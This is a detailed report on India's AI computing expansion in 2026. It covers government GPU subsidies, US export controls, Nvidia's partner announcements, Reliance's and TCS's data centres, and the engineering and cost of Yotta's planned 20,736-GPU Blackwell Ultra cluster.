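*India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) describes some of the practical obstacles. Abhijeet Kate, a consultant, complained of a seven-day limit on leases for fine-tuning, in which a company adapts an existing model with further training. He also said that over 60% of the start-ups asking for access wanted to run models for users. Those start-ups need GPUs every day for years at a predictable price, which a short subsidised lease does not provide. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, added that many of the available GPUs are better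 suited to running models than to training large ones.

By October 2026 the government had accepted that demand was too low. A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government was therefore likely to encourage providers to sell GPU time abroad at commercial prices. In the next bidding round, for 10,000 GPUs, it would also buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and pass it on to users as they applied.

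The new terms would shift the risk of idle GPUs from providers to the government, which would pay for them whether or not they were used. Until now the scheme has paid providers nothing for idle GPUs. Running 10,000 GPUs continuously for five years, or 438 million GPU hours, would cost about ₹5,040 crore at the scheme's average price of ₹115 an hour, more than the Mission's entire computing budget of ₹4,563 crore. Users' contributions would recover part of the cost, but only for the hours they used. The government would have to choose cheaper chips, buy less than full-time use or find more money.

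Yotta has pledged over 10,000 GPUs from its new cluster to the Mission. A five-year purchase would make that pledge much easier to finance than the older terms would, but it is unclear whether the new terms would apply to those GPUs.

### The tax holiday for foreign cloud companies

In her budget speech on 1 February 2026, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for any foreign company that provides cloud services globally from data centres in India. The company would have to sell through an Indian reseller to serve Indian customers.

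If a foreign company runs its service on machines in India, the tax authorities may argue that it has a business there and owes tax on some of its worldwide profit. The proposed exemption would remove that risk, while the Indian reseller and the Indian data centre owner would still pay tax on their own income.

Sitharaman also proposed a simpler tax rule for cases where a foreign cloud company and its Indian data centre provider belong to the same group. Tax authorities often suspect such groups of setting artificial prices between their own companies to move profits abroad. Under the proposal, they would accept the Indian company's prices if it reported a profit of 15% on its costs, or ₹15 crore on ₹100 crore spent running the data centre.

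Yotta and Larsen & Toubro would gain only indirectly, if the tax holiday brought them foreign tenants. Nvidia's use of Yotta's cluster for DGX Cloud looks like the kind of arrangement Sitharaman had in mind. The tax holiday does not help an Indian start-up that rents GPUs directly from Yotta or E2E.

### American export rules

When Yotta ordered its first H100s, American law did not generally require a licence to export such chips to India. Rules issued in October 2023 covered China and a list of other countries, along with companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo, wherever those companies operated.

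In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have extended export licensing for advanced AI chips to most of the world. The United States and 18 close allies would have had nearly unrestricted access. India was not among the 18, so it would have been limited to about 50,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, over three years. A buyer could have imported up to about 1,700 H100s a year without those chips counting toward the limit. A company that met American security standards could have applied for a much larger allowance of its own, and a government could have doubled its country's limit by signing an agreement with the US government.

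The rule gave each chip a score, which is roughly its speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so India's limit of 790 million equaled about 50,000 H100s. Blackwell Ultra's speed with 4-bit numbers gives it more than three times the H100's score. Yotta's 20,736 GPUs would therefore have counted as over 65,000 H100s and exceeded the country's entire limit, unless Yotta had obtained its own allowance.

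Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing among other things that the rule treated dozens of countries as second-tier partners. The decision removed India's limit before it took effect but left the October 2023 controls in place. Removing the limit made the February 2026 agreements possible at their announced size.

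In a joint trade statement in early February 2026, India and the United States agreed to increase trade in technology products significantly, including GPUs and other goods for data centres. India also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods, including technology products, over five years. The statement contains no number of GPUs and no promise about export licences. On 20 February, two days after Nvidia's announcement, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Like the trade statement, the declaration is a political commitment, and a company could not use it in place of an export licence.

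Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips had been renting them abroad. A US interim rule of 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later, requires a licence for an overseas data centre that supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. If the points are the same as in the 2025 rule, 12 million is about 760 H100s, or little more than 200 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. An Indian operator with no Chinese customers needs no licence under this rule, but it has to know who its customers are.

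Suppliers set stricter limits than the law required. On 7 November, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia wanted foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Less than three weeks later, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms. A neocloud is a newer cloud company that specialises in renting out GPUs.

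Faisal, citing a report by The Information, adds that Nvidia had begun to demand customer lists from neoclouds before allocating chips, and that it could take chips back if a data centre fell behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment. If Nvidia takes back chips over delays in India, a company with a delay like Yotta's in 2024 could lose its place in the queue as well as months of rent.

### Nvidia's location checks

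On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking the identity and location of its chips. American export officials could then audit the results, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The announcement came three days before Jensen Huang was due to testify to a Senate committee about export controls.

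Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, and it estimates their location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signal delay limits how far away a GPU can be, because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer at a known address in Mumbai sends a message to a GPU and gets the answer a millisecond later, the GPU can be at most 100 kilometres away, since the signal had to go there and back. Busy networks and indirect cables make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer.

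Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. They can therefore show that a chip is near Mumbai and not in China, but not which data centre in Navi Mumbai houses it. They also cannot show who is using the chip, because a GPU can stay in Yotta's building while someone in another country rents it over the internet. This is why Washington and Nvidia now ask about customers too.

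Yotta and E2E probably are covered, since both fit Nvidia's description of companies based outside the United States that rent out Nvidia GPUs. This is an inference from the wording of the requirement, not from a list of companies. Larsen and Toubro's position is less certain because Nvidia could treat either its Indian subsidiary, LTN Compute, or its American customer, Together AI, as the neocloud. The check should be a modest burden for all of them, since their GPUs are supposed to stay in known buildings in India.

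## What was agreed on 18 February 2026, company by company

Nvidia published three blog posts for the summit, which named about 25 Indian companies and organisations, not counting investors. Only Yotta, Larsen and Toubro and E2E agreed to build GPU capacity. Most of the others were using Nvidia's software to train models, design products or automate work. Reliance and TCS were in that larger group, although some press reports listed them as GPU partners. Both were also planning their own data centres. By June, Reliance was bringing Nvidia GPUs into service that the February agreements did not cover.

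### The three posts

Puri's post covers computing sites, Indian AI models and research. *NVIDIA and Global Industrial Software Leaders Partner With India's Largest Manufacturers*, an unsigned NVIDIA post, covers factories. The third post, Fanelli's *India’s Global Systems Integrators Build Next Wave of Enterprise Agents*, covers IT services companies. NVIDIA's blog index dates the last two 17 February, presumably because it was still the 17th in California when they went online.

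Jensen Huang did not attend the summit. Jay Puri, an executive vice president, led Nvidia's delegation (Shrikanth G, 2026, *NVIDIA’s India AI Impact Summit pre-brief maps a five-layer stack*). Huang had presented the 2023 agreements with Reliance and Tata in person in Bengaluru (Biddappa, *NVIDIA Partners With India Giants to Advance AI*). This time he contributed a statement about the Larsen and Toubro venture, EnterpriseAM reported.

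The table groups the main companies by what they agreed to do and quotes the words that best show how firm each commitment was. The wording is all Nvidia's, so it is evidence of how Nvidia described the plans, not of what anyone had signed.

| Company | Role | Nvidia's wording | How firm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotta | Build GPU capacity | "powered by over 20,000 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs" | A plan in the present tense. GPU count, no date | Puri |
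| Larsen and Toubro | Build GPU capacity | "is building sovereign, gigawatt-scale NVIDIA AI factory infrastructure" | A "roadmap" for two sites. Megawatts, but no GPU count or date | Puri |
| E2E Networks | Build GPU capacity | "is building an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU cluster" | Work under way on chips already bought. No GPU count | Puri |
| Netweb | Make and sell servers | "is launching" its new systems | A product launch. No orders named | Puri |
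| Sarvam AI | Train models | "pre-trained from scratch" | Finished | Puri |
| BharatGen | Train models | "has developed" a 17-billion-parameter model | Finished | Puri |
| Gnani.ai | Train models | "is building" a 14-billion-parameter model | Under way | Puri |
| National Payments Corporation of India | Train a model | "is exploring training" | Undecided | Puri |
| Reliance New Energy | Use factory design software | "is expanding its collaboration with NVIDIA and Siemens" | Continuing work. No size, cost or date | NVIDIA |
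| TCS | Use camera and robot software | "is also deploying physical AI applications" | In use at Tata Motors, extent unknown | NVIDIA |
| TCS | Unclear | "is investing in large-scale AI infrastructure" | No GPU count, supplier, site or date | NVIDIA |
| Hero MotoCorp | Use engineering software | "is utilizing Siemens Xcelerator and NVIDIA infrastructure" | In use, extent unknown | NVIDIA |
| Havells | Use engineering software | "has obtained 6x faster fluid dynamic simulations" | In use, with a result | NVIDIA |
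| Infosys | Train a coding model | "developed a new small language model for coding" | Finished | Fanelli |
| Wipro | Use AI agent software | "Deployed for a major U.S. healthcare insurance provider" | In use by a customer | Fanelli |
| Persistent Systems | Use drug discovery software | "is working with NVIDIA" | Under way | Fanelli |

Nvidia was most definite about software and models that already existed. Its statements about computing sites are harder to trust. For example, it described Yotta's planned cluster in the present tense. At a press briefing, Vishal Dhupar, who heads Nvidia in South Asia, spoke more carefully of Yotta "augmenting" its cloud. Digital Watch's *Nvidia partnerships bolster India’s bid to become AI hub* (2026) correctly reported that Yotta "plans to deploy" the GPUs. For Larsen and Toubro, "gigawatt" describes a distant aim, because the two sites on the roadmap totaled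 70 MW.

### The model builders

Dhupar told reporters that 12 Indian organisations were building models with Nvidia's help. Puri described ten users of Nemotron (Nvidia's collection of open models, datasets and tools) and related data-preparation software. Some were training models, and others were adding existing ones to their products. Nemotron models can run on any machine with Nvidia GPUs, so the free software also supports Nvidia's chip sales.

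Sarvam had done the most training. It trained models of 3 billion, 30 billion and about 100 billion parameters from scratch, starting from random parameters rather than another company's finished model. It used an Nvidia tool to select text in 22 Indian languages and added some of Nvidia's own datasets. It ran the training with Nvidia's NeMo framework and Megatron-LM, which also divided the work among GPUs. Sarvam then improved the models with reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and adjusts its parameters to make successful answers more likely.

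BharatGen, which the Indian government supports, also built its model from scratch. The model is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the network into parts and uses only a few for each word. This reduces the calculation needed for each word, but the whole model must still fit in memory. Its 17 billion parameters fit easily on one B200, unlike those of Sarvam's largest model.

Speech models matter in India because many people there use AI in languages they would rather speak than type. Gnani.ai was training a model that takes speech as input and produces speech directly, with a 32-billion-parameter version to follow. Nvidia said Gnani.ai had cut the cost of running its models 15-fold, enough to support more than 10 million calls a day. Chariot was developing an 8-billion-parameter text-to-speech model. Shrikanth G reported 88 billion, probably because "an 8 billion" sounds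 like "88 billion".

The National Payments Corporation, which runs India's retail payment systems, was considering using its own data to adapt an existing Nvidia model, Nemotron 3 Nano, to answer customers' questions in several languages. CoRover was already using Nvidia's speech software in a system that handled more than 5,000 bookings a day for the national railway's ticketing company.

Nvidia offered developers who lack Indian data a set of 21 million profiles of fictional people, generated to match public census statistics. Dhupar presented it as a way to reflect Indian culture in a model without using personal data. The profiles can reproduce the census mix of ages, jobs and regions, but they contain no new evidence about how people in those groups speak.

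Gnani.ai works through E2E, as Sarvam did through Yotta, so these agreements were partly about who would use Indian capacity. But none of the model builders promised to buy a stated amount of GPU time.

The IT services companies needed much less computing. Infosys built a coding model with 2.5 billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary desktop computer. Wipro's system for an American health insurer used AI agents to handle 42% of incoming calls. Tech Mahindra had trained an 8-billion-parameter model for Indian classrooms and was developing a system that recommends repairs to telephone engineers. Fanelli mentioned no GPU purchase by any of these companies. The only GPU number he gave, 38,000 "secured in September", closely matches the IndiaAI Mission's count of "onboarded" GPUs.

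### Servers, research and start-ups

Netweb was selling servers, so its part in the announcements would add computing capacity only once customers bought them. Its new server has four Blackwell GPUs, half as many as the HGX servers that E2E uses, and two of Nvidia's Grace central processors. Netweb makes these servers and a local version of the DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop AI computer, in India under the government's "Make in India" programme. Nvidia still supplies the chips for both.

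Nvidia's research agreement was with the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, a government body that funds universities. Institutions with grants from the foundation would get Nvidia's business AI software free, along with technical mentoring and training events. Puri did not promise them any GPUs, so they would still need to find computing time elsewhere, for example through the IndiaAI scheme.

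Five venture capital firms, Peak XV, Z47, Elevation Capital, Nexus Venture Partners and Accel India, agreed to work with Nvidia to find and fund AI start-ups. Puri gave no amount. The Hans India's *Nvidia Expands India Footprint With Major GPU Partnerships at AI Summit* reported that the India Deep-Tech Alliance, a group of investors and technology companies, had pledged $1 billion for Indian AI start-ups over three years. Nvidia had joined the alliance the previous November, but the newspaper gave no figure for its share of the pledge.

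### Digital twins and factory cameras

A digital twin is a computer model of a physical object or process, such as a machine or a factory. Engineers can try a change in the model before making it in the real thing. Suppose a planned production line has one machine that makes 60 solar panels an hour and a second that can test only 50. A simulation would show ten untested panels piling up every hour, and the engineers could add another testing machine before construction. Once the factory opens, data from its sensors can keep the model up to date.

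Reliance New Energy, the clean energy arm of Reliance Industries, agreed to use this technology for its gigafactories, which are very large plants for products such as solar panels. Siemens, the German engineering company, would supply the digital twin software, and Nvidia's Omniverse would help simulate the plants faster and more precisely. The agreement extended work that Reliance and Nvidia had shown in October 2024.

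TCS was using Nvidia's software in factories that were already running. At Tata Motors, it connected ordinary cameras to image-analysis software that could check the quality of parts and spot breaches of safety rules as they happened. TCS was also using four-legged robots for inspections in potentially dangerous places. Tata Consulting Engineers, a separate company in the Tata group, was launching its own digital twin product, with trials at the company building India's high-speed railway and at two electricity companies.

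None of the manufacturers announced GPU capacity that outside customers could rent. These programs need GPUs, but an engineering department can buy or rent a modest number for its own designs. Havells, which makes electrical equipment, used GPUs to simulate airflow through its appliances six times faster.

### Why the press counted Reliance and TCS as GPU partners

The Hans India put "GPU Partnerships" in its headline and named four partners: Reliance New Energy, TCS, Hero MotoCorp and Larsen and Toubro's semiconductor company. It did not mention Yotta or E2E. It said the agreements would give the four companies access to Nvidia's chips, open models and software. But Larsen and Toubro's semiconductor company was using the American software company Cadence's chip design program, which runs on Nvidia GPUs. Its parent, Larsen and Toubro, had the agreement to build data centres.

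A second list was more accurate but no easier to interpret. Upstox's *Reliance Industries, L&T, E2E Networks, Infosys, Delhivery among top firms* (2026) described all of these companies as having "partnered with NVIDIA". That was true of the four that appear in Nvidia's posts, if Reliance New Energy counts as its parent, Reliance Industries. Readers could not tell from the headline that two of the four were building computing sites while Reliance and Infosys were using software.

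Nvidia contributed to the confusion by writing in its manufacturing post that India's largest manufacturers were building "AI factories for design and manufacturing". Puri used the same term for data centres that day, but Dhupar explained that in this post he meant actual factories that use AI from design to operation. The 2023 agreements with Reliance and Tata were for supercomputers, so a reporter who remembered them had some reason to expect similar agreements.

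In a post about its partners, Nvidia wrote that TCS was "investing in large-scale AI infrastructure". Readers could make the same mistake here, because Nvidia did not write that the infrastructure would contain its chips. Two days earlier, TCS had announced a data centre agreement with AMD.

### Reliance's data centres and its Nvidia GPUs

Reliance presented its main computing plan separately from Nvidia's announcement. Its $110 billion pledge included data centres at Jamnagar in Gujarat that would eventually reach a gigawatt. Free Press Journal's *Jio AI Bharat Ki Sanskruti Mein Phoolega* reported that the first 120 megawatts would open in the second half of 2026, and that Reliance had up to 10 gigawatts of surplus green power. Mukesh Ambani argued that India "cannot afford to rent intelligence", much as Huang had in 2024. Entrepreneur India's *India Cannot Afford to Rent Intelligence* (2026)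 reported that the pledge covers both AI and data infrastructure, so the $110 billion is not a budget for GPUs.

Four months later, at Reliance Industries' annual shareholders' meeting on 19 June, Akash Ambani, who manages Jio Platforms, announced that the group's AI company, Reliance Intelligence, was "operationalising an initial fleet" of Nvidia GB300s. The GB300 combines Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the type in Yotta's planned cluster, with an Nvidia CPU. The fleet was equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s for inference, according to Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 19 June 2026* (2026).

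Reliance did not give the actual number of GPUs, which depends on how many H100s each one counts as. Under the scoring method in the abandoned American export rule, a Blackwell Ultra GPU counts as a little over three H100s, so the fleet would have about 24,000 GPUs. But Dhupar claimed at the February briefing that Blackwell performs 30 times as well as Hopper, and at that ratio the fleet would need only 2,500 GPUs.

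The larger GPU count fits the power supply better. Ambani expected the first 120 MW to support the equivalent of over 200,000 H100s. If each GPU counted as 30 H100s, only about 6,700 GPUs would share the 120 MW. Each would use 18 kilowatts, 12 times what xAI's Colossus needed per chip. If each GPU counted as a little over three H100s, there would be about 63,000 GPUs using 1.9 kilowatts each, which is plausible for a newer chip. If GPUs of this type would use the whole 120 MW, as these figures assume, Reliance's first fleet was probably larger than Yotta's planned cluster of 20,736.

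"Operationalising" suggests that at least some of the chips had arrived, but Ambani did not say when customers could use them, give a price, or connect the purchase with the February agreement. Press reports that called Reliance a GPU partner in February were therefore wrong about that agreement, although Reliance did become, or was about to become, a large Nvidia customer.

Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026) reported that businesses would keep ownership and control of the models they ran on Reliance's machines. Reliance used "sovereign" to mean both this and keeping the computing in India. Reliance would own the site and supply the solar power. The first 120 MW was now due by the end of 2026, the latest date allowed by the February timetable, so it was not yet late in early December.

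Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026) announced on 10 June that Reliance would design, build and operate a data centre for Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta will lease capacity there for its worldwide services. The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026) reports that the 168 MW centre is due within two years, with an option to expand. The joint statement did not name a chip supplier. The 168 MW will serve Meta, so it does not count towards Reliance's own GPU capacity.

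### TCS, AMD and OpenAI

TCS set up a subsidiary, HyperVault, in 2025 to build data centres for AI companies and large cloud providers. Under an agreement dated 16 February (AMD, 2026), TCS and AMD would develop a version of AMD's Helios for India, using AMD's MI455X GPUs. Helios is a design for a full cabinet of processors, memory and networking that works as one system.

The size of the deal is less certain than the headlines suggested. In the summary at the top of its announcement, AMD promised Indian businesses access to "a new 200MW deployment", which is the version Nolan reported. In the main text, the companies agreed only to offer a "blueprint supporting up to 200 MW of capacity" and to work with customers on building it. At Colossus's power use, 200 MW would run about 130,000 chips, or fewer of a newer type. But AMD announced no GPU order, site or opening date, so it is safer to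 rely on the main text and class the deal, among the four stages, as an announced design.

Around the same time, TCS signed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as HyperVault's anchor customer, EnterpriseAM reported. A customer of that size gives HyperVault a much stronger reason to build than a blueprint does. The agreement was part of Stargate, OpenAI's international data centre programme.

On 5 September, HyperVault announced a campus of up to one gigawatt in Hyderabad. The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026) reported that the company had secured 264 acres and would build in phases as customers appeared. HyperVault and its partners expected to invest up to ₹70,000 crore, or $7.4 billion according to The Express Tribune's *India's TCS unit to invest up to $7.4 billion* (2026), but the full capacity and investment depended on demand.

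That budget probably does not include many GPUs. It comes to $7.4 million per megawatt at the campus's full size, while the hardware alone in Colossus cost about $23 million per megawatt. HyperVault could build the shell, power supply and cooling for $7.4 billion, but tenants would have to supply most of the computers. HyperVault did not name a chip supplier for Hyderabad, and there is no sign that TCS ordered Nvidia GPUs between February and early December 2026. Nvidia's chips could still be used on the campus if a tenant such as OpenAI chooses them.

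## Yotta's 20,736-GPU cluster: hardware, cost and Nvidia's contract

Yotta's plan was the most specific of the three computing projects in Nvidia's February 2026 announcements. It gave a GPU count, an investment, a building and an opening date, so outsiders can check whether it is feasible. The engineering mostly is, since the cluster should fit in the building Yotta named and, used as a whole, could train a very large model in about two months. The finances are tighter, because at the minimum figures Yotta gave, Nvidia's payments over four years would cover the purchase of Nvidia's share of the hardware and almost nothing else.

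### One chip and one server

A B300 consists of two large pieces of silicon that software treats as a single processor. It has 288 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 8 terabytes a second. The H100s that Yotta already had hold 80 gigabytes and read at 3.35 terabytes a second. In the B300 version for eight-GPU servers, about 268 gigabytes are usable, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. That is enough to hold Sarvam's 210-gigabyte model, which is too large for one B200.

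Memory speed limits how fast a model can generate text, because for each token the chip has to read all the parameters the model uses. Reading 210 gigabytes takes about 26 milliseconds, so a model of that size that used every parameter could generate at most 38 tokens a second for one user. One read can serve many users, though, and cloud companies rely on this to make money. Yotta advertised a cluster that could handle millions of prompts at once. Two million prompts would be fewer than 100 per GPU, which is plausible for a small model and short prompts.

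One B300 does 2.25 million billion calculations a second (2.25 petaflops) with 16-bit numbers, 4.5 petaflops with 8-bit numbers and 13.5 petaflops with 4-bit numbers. Developers usually train models with 16 or 8 bits and use 4 bits mainly to run finished ones. Nvidia lists speeds twice as high for 16 and 8 bits because it assumes that half the numbers in a table are zeros in a fixed pattern that the chip can skip. Ordinary training rarely meets that condition. Yotta could advertise the same cluster as 47 exaflops or 373 exaflops, depending on the precision and whether it assumes those zeros.

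Yotta chose the HGX design, in which Nvidia supplies a board with eight linked GPUs and another manufacturer builds the server around it. The links, called NVLink, let each GPU send 900 gigabytes a second to the others while receiving as much. This lets the eight GPUs share a model too large for one. Nvidia also sells a finished server with the same eight GPUs, the DGX B300, which consumes 14.5 kilowatts according to its manual. The GPUs use about two-thirds of that, at 1,200 watts each. Most of the rest goes to two CPUs, the fans and the network cards.

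Nvidia sells a denser alternative, the GB300 NVL72, in which NVLink joins 72 GPUs in one cabinet. Reliance later bought GB300s. The NVL72 is faster for the largest models because more of the traffic between GPUs stays on NVLink. But eight-GPU servers are easier to rent out in small pieces, and Yotta can divide a single B300 into as many as seven separate parts with 34 gigabytes of memory each. This suits the IndiaAI Mission's users, many of whom need only a fraction of a server.

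### How 2,592 servers work together

At eight GPUs per server, 20,736 GPUs need 2,592 servers. During training, each group of GPUs works on different text and calculates its own corrections to the model's parameters. The groups must combine these corrections before any group can start the next step. For a model with 105 billion parameters, at two bytes per correction, the corrections take up about 210 gigabytes. Moving them out of one server would take 28 minutes on an office network running at 1 gigabit a second.

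Yotta specified Nvidia's Quantum-X800 InfiniBand, a network that carries 800 gigabits a second on each link. A DGX B300 has eight such links, one per GPU, which together could move the same 210 gigabytes in about a quarter of a second. According to Nvidia, the network's switches can do calculations on data as it passes through, such as adding up corrections, and they reroute traffic around busy links. Even so, each GPU can send data nine times as fast inside its server as to another server, so engineers divide a model so that the GPUs exchanging the most data sit on the same board.

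Nvidia's (2025) reference design for B300 clusters groups servers into units of 72. Each unit has eight switches, and each switch connects to one GPU in every server. Two GPUs on the same switch can reach each other through that switch alone. Traffic to other units passes through a second layer of switches. Each lower switch has 144 ports, 72 for GPUs and 72 for the upper layer, so the upward links can carry everything the GPUs send.

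Yotta's 2,592 servers make exactly 36 of these units. Nvidia's data sheet for the switch lists the maximum size of a two-layer network as 10,368 connections, exactly half of 20,736. Yotta probably chose its total to fill two such networks, each with 216 switches and over 20,000 cables. Joining them at full speed would normally require a third layer of switches, but the February release did not describe the layout. The split would also match the customers, since Nvidia was expected to take about half the cluster and Yotta pledged "over 10,000" GPUs to the IndiaAI Mission.

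Another reason to separate them is that Nvidia designed its DGX version for a single organisation and does not support sharing it among unrelated customers. Nvidia could use its half as a single organisation, but Yotta would need additional software in the other half to prevent the Mission's start-ups and researchers from accessing each other's data.

The table builds up the cluster from Nvidia's specifications. Speeds are for 16-bit numbers with no zeros skipped, and power covers only the servers.

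| Level | GPUs | Memory | Speed | Server power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One B300 | 1 | 268 gigabytes | 2.25 petaflops | – |
| One server | 8 | 2.1 terabytes | 18 petaflops | 14.5 kilowatts |
| Unit of 72 servers | 576 | 151 terabytes | 1.3 exaflops | 1 MW |
| Half the cluster | 10,368 | 2,700 terabytes | 23 exaflops | 19 MW |
| Whole cluster | 20,736 | 5,400 terabytes | 47 exaflops | 38 MW |

### What 40 petabytes of storage are for

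GPU memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the cluster also needs permanent storage. Yotta promised over 40 petabytes (40,000 terabytes), nearly 2 terabytes per GPU. Ten trillion tokens of training text, at four bytes each, would take up only 40 terabytes, a thousandth of the total. Images and video need far more, and hundreds of customers would each keep their own data and models there.

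Storage also helps a long training run recover from breakdowns. If each GPU failed once in five years on average, one of the 20,736 would fail about every two hours. A single failure can stop a job using the whole cluster, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which they can restart. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 14 terabytes, assuming 14 bytes per parameter for the model and the training software's records.

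Nvidia notes that training usually pauses while the system saves a checkpoint, so storage speed matters as well as size. For a system of 576 servers, it recommends a write speed of 320 gigabytes a second, or ideally 992. Saving 14 terabytes would take 14 seconds at the higher speed and 44 at the lower one, so a developer who saved every hour at the lower speed would lose about 1% of the cluster's time. Yotta did not give its storage speed.

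### Electricity, cooling and water

Yotta planned to put the cluster in D2, a 60 MW building on its Greater Noida campus. The estimate below starts from the power consumption of Nvidia's fan-cooled server and adds assumed allowances for the network, storage and cooling.

| Part | Assumption | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 2,592 at 14.5 kilowatts | 37.6 MW |
| Network and storage | 10% of the servers' power | 3.8 MW |
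| Cooling and electrical losses | 20 to 40% of the computing equipment's power | 8.3 to 16.5 MW |
| Total | | 50 to 58 MW |

Yotta did not say whether the 60 MW covers only the computing equipment or the whole building, but the cluster fits either way. If it covers only the equipment, the cluster would use 41 MW, or about 70% of it. If it covers the whole building, there is little to spare, especially in a Delhi summer, when cooling takes the most power. SemiAnalysis estimates 1.9 kilowatts per B300 for everything, or 39 MW for the cluster, which would leave more room. Yotta was also about to bring another 8,000 GPUs into service, which could fill the building if they were going there too.

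The release also mentioned "additional capacity" from Navi Mumbai, more than 1,000 kilometres away. A signal takes over five milliseconds to travel that far through optical fibre, and the links between cities carry much less data than those inside a cluster. GPUs in Navi Mumbai could serve the same customers but would add little to the same training job. The estimate suggests Yotta didn't need to split the cluster.

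Liquid cooling helps because nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, and a litre of water absorbs over 3,000 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature. Nvidia's fan-cooled server moves about 42 cubic metres of air a minute with its fans at 70% speed, so 2,592 of them would move about 110,000 cubic metres a minute. In a liquid-cooled server, pipes carry coolant to metal plates on the hottest chips, so the fans need to move much less air. Supermicro (2025), which makes liquid-cooled B300 servers, advertises lower power use and fewer cabinets. Its systems come in units of 1,152 GPUs, and Yotta's total equals exactly 18 of these units, but Yotta did not name its server maker in February.

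Liquid cooling recirculates the same coolant, so it uses little water itself. Water consumption depends on how the building gets rid of the heat. Removing all 41 MW of heat by evaporation would take nearly 1.5 million litres of water a day. Dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator, would use almost none but need more electricity on hot days. Yotta did not say which method it would use or give a figure for water consumption.

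Yotta listed its own high-voltage substations and "green energy sourcing" among the advantages of its sites, but did not name a power supplier or say what share of the power would be renewable. A permit or a supply contract would be better evidence than the company's own claims. Two days before the release, Gupta had warned that widespread use of AI in India would sharply increase demand for electricity, Business Today reported.

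The release also stated an ambition to grow beyond one million GPUs within three to five years. Yotta's two campuses would have 2,250 MW at full size, enough for about 940,000 GPUs at 2.4 kilowatts each, the low end of the estimate for the new cluster. To get close to one million, Yotta would have to finish and fill both campuses or find more efficient chips. Yotta gave no cost, supplier commitment or customer for the expansion.

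### Training a model with 10²⁶ operations

Yotta and Nvidia described the cluster as large enough for "frontier-scale" models, meaning models close to the most capable of their time. One way to test this is to calculate how long the cluster would take to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a model falls under California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a run of this size would train a model with a trillion active parameters on roughly 17 trillion tokens.

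The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply 20,736 GPUs by 2.25 petaflops. The cluster's maximum speed with 16-bit numbers is 4.67 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
2. Multiply by the share of that speed that real training achieves. GPUs spend much of their time waiting for memory and the network, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. This leaves 1.87 × 10¹⁹.
3. Divide 10²⁶ by this speed. The answer is 5.36 million seconds, or 62 days.

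Half the cluster would need 124 days. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Precision and share of maximum speed | Whole cluster | Half the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30% | 83 days | 165 days |
| 16-bit, 40% | 62 days | 124 days |
| 8-bit, 30% | 41 days | 83 days |
| 8-bit, 40% | 31 days | 62 days |

These times leave out breakdowns and the experiments developers run before the final run, which also take a lot of computing time. Still, the cluster would be a big step up for India. At the same 16-bit precision and 40% of maximum speed, the 4,096 H100s that Sarvam used would need nearly two years for the same final run.

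The times for half the cluster are more realistic, because Yotta had promised the GPUs to two separate customers. An Indian developer would still need the Mission's entire share for two to four months, while every other start-up and researcher waited. More likely, several developers would get a few thousand GPUs each. The hardware could train a model of this size, but Yotta's announced plans would make such a run difficult to schedule.

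### What $2 billion buys

Yotta's investment of "over $2 billion" works out to at least about $96,000 for each of the 20,736 GPUs. Yotta described it as investment in "Blackwell Ultra infrastructure", which suggests that it covers the servers, network and storage, but it is unclear whether it includes the building.

Yotta's $500 million investment in its first 8,192 H100s works out to about $61,000 each. Including the surrounding equipment, a B300 therefore costs about 58% more than an H100 did. It has over three times as much memory and is 2.25 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, so Yotta would pay about 30% less for each unit of 16-bit speed.

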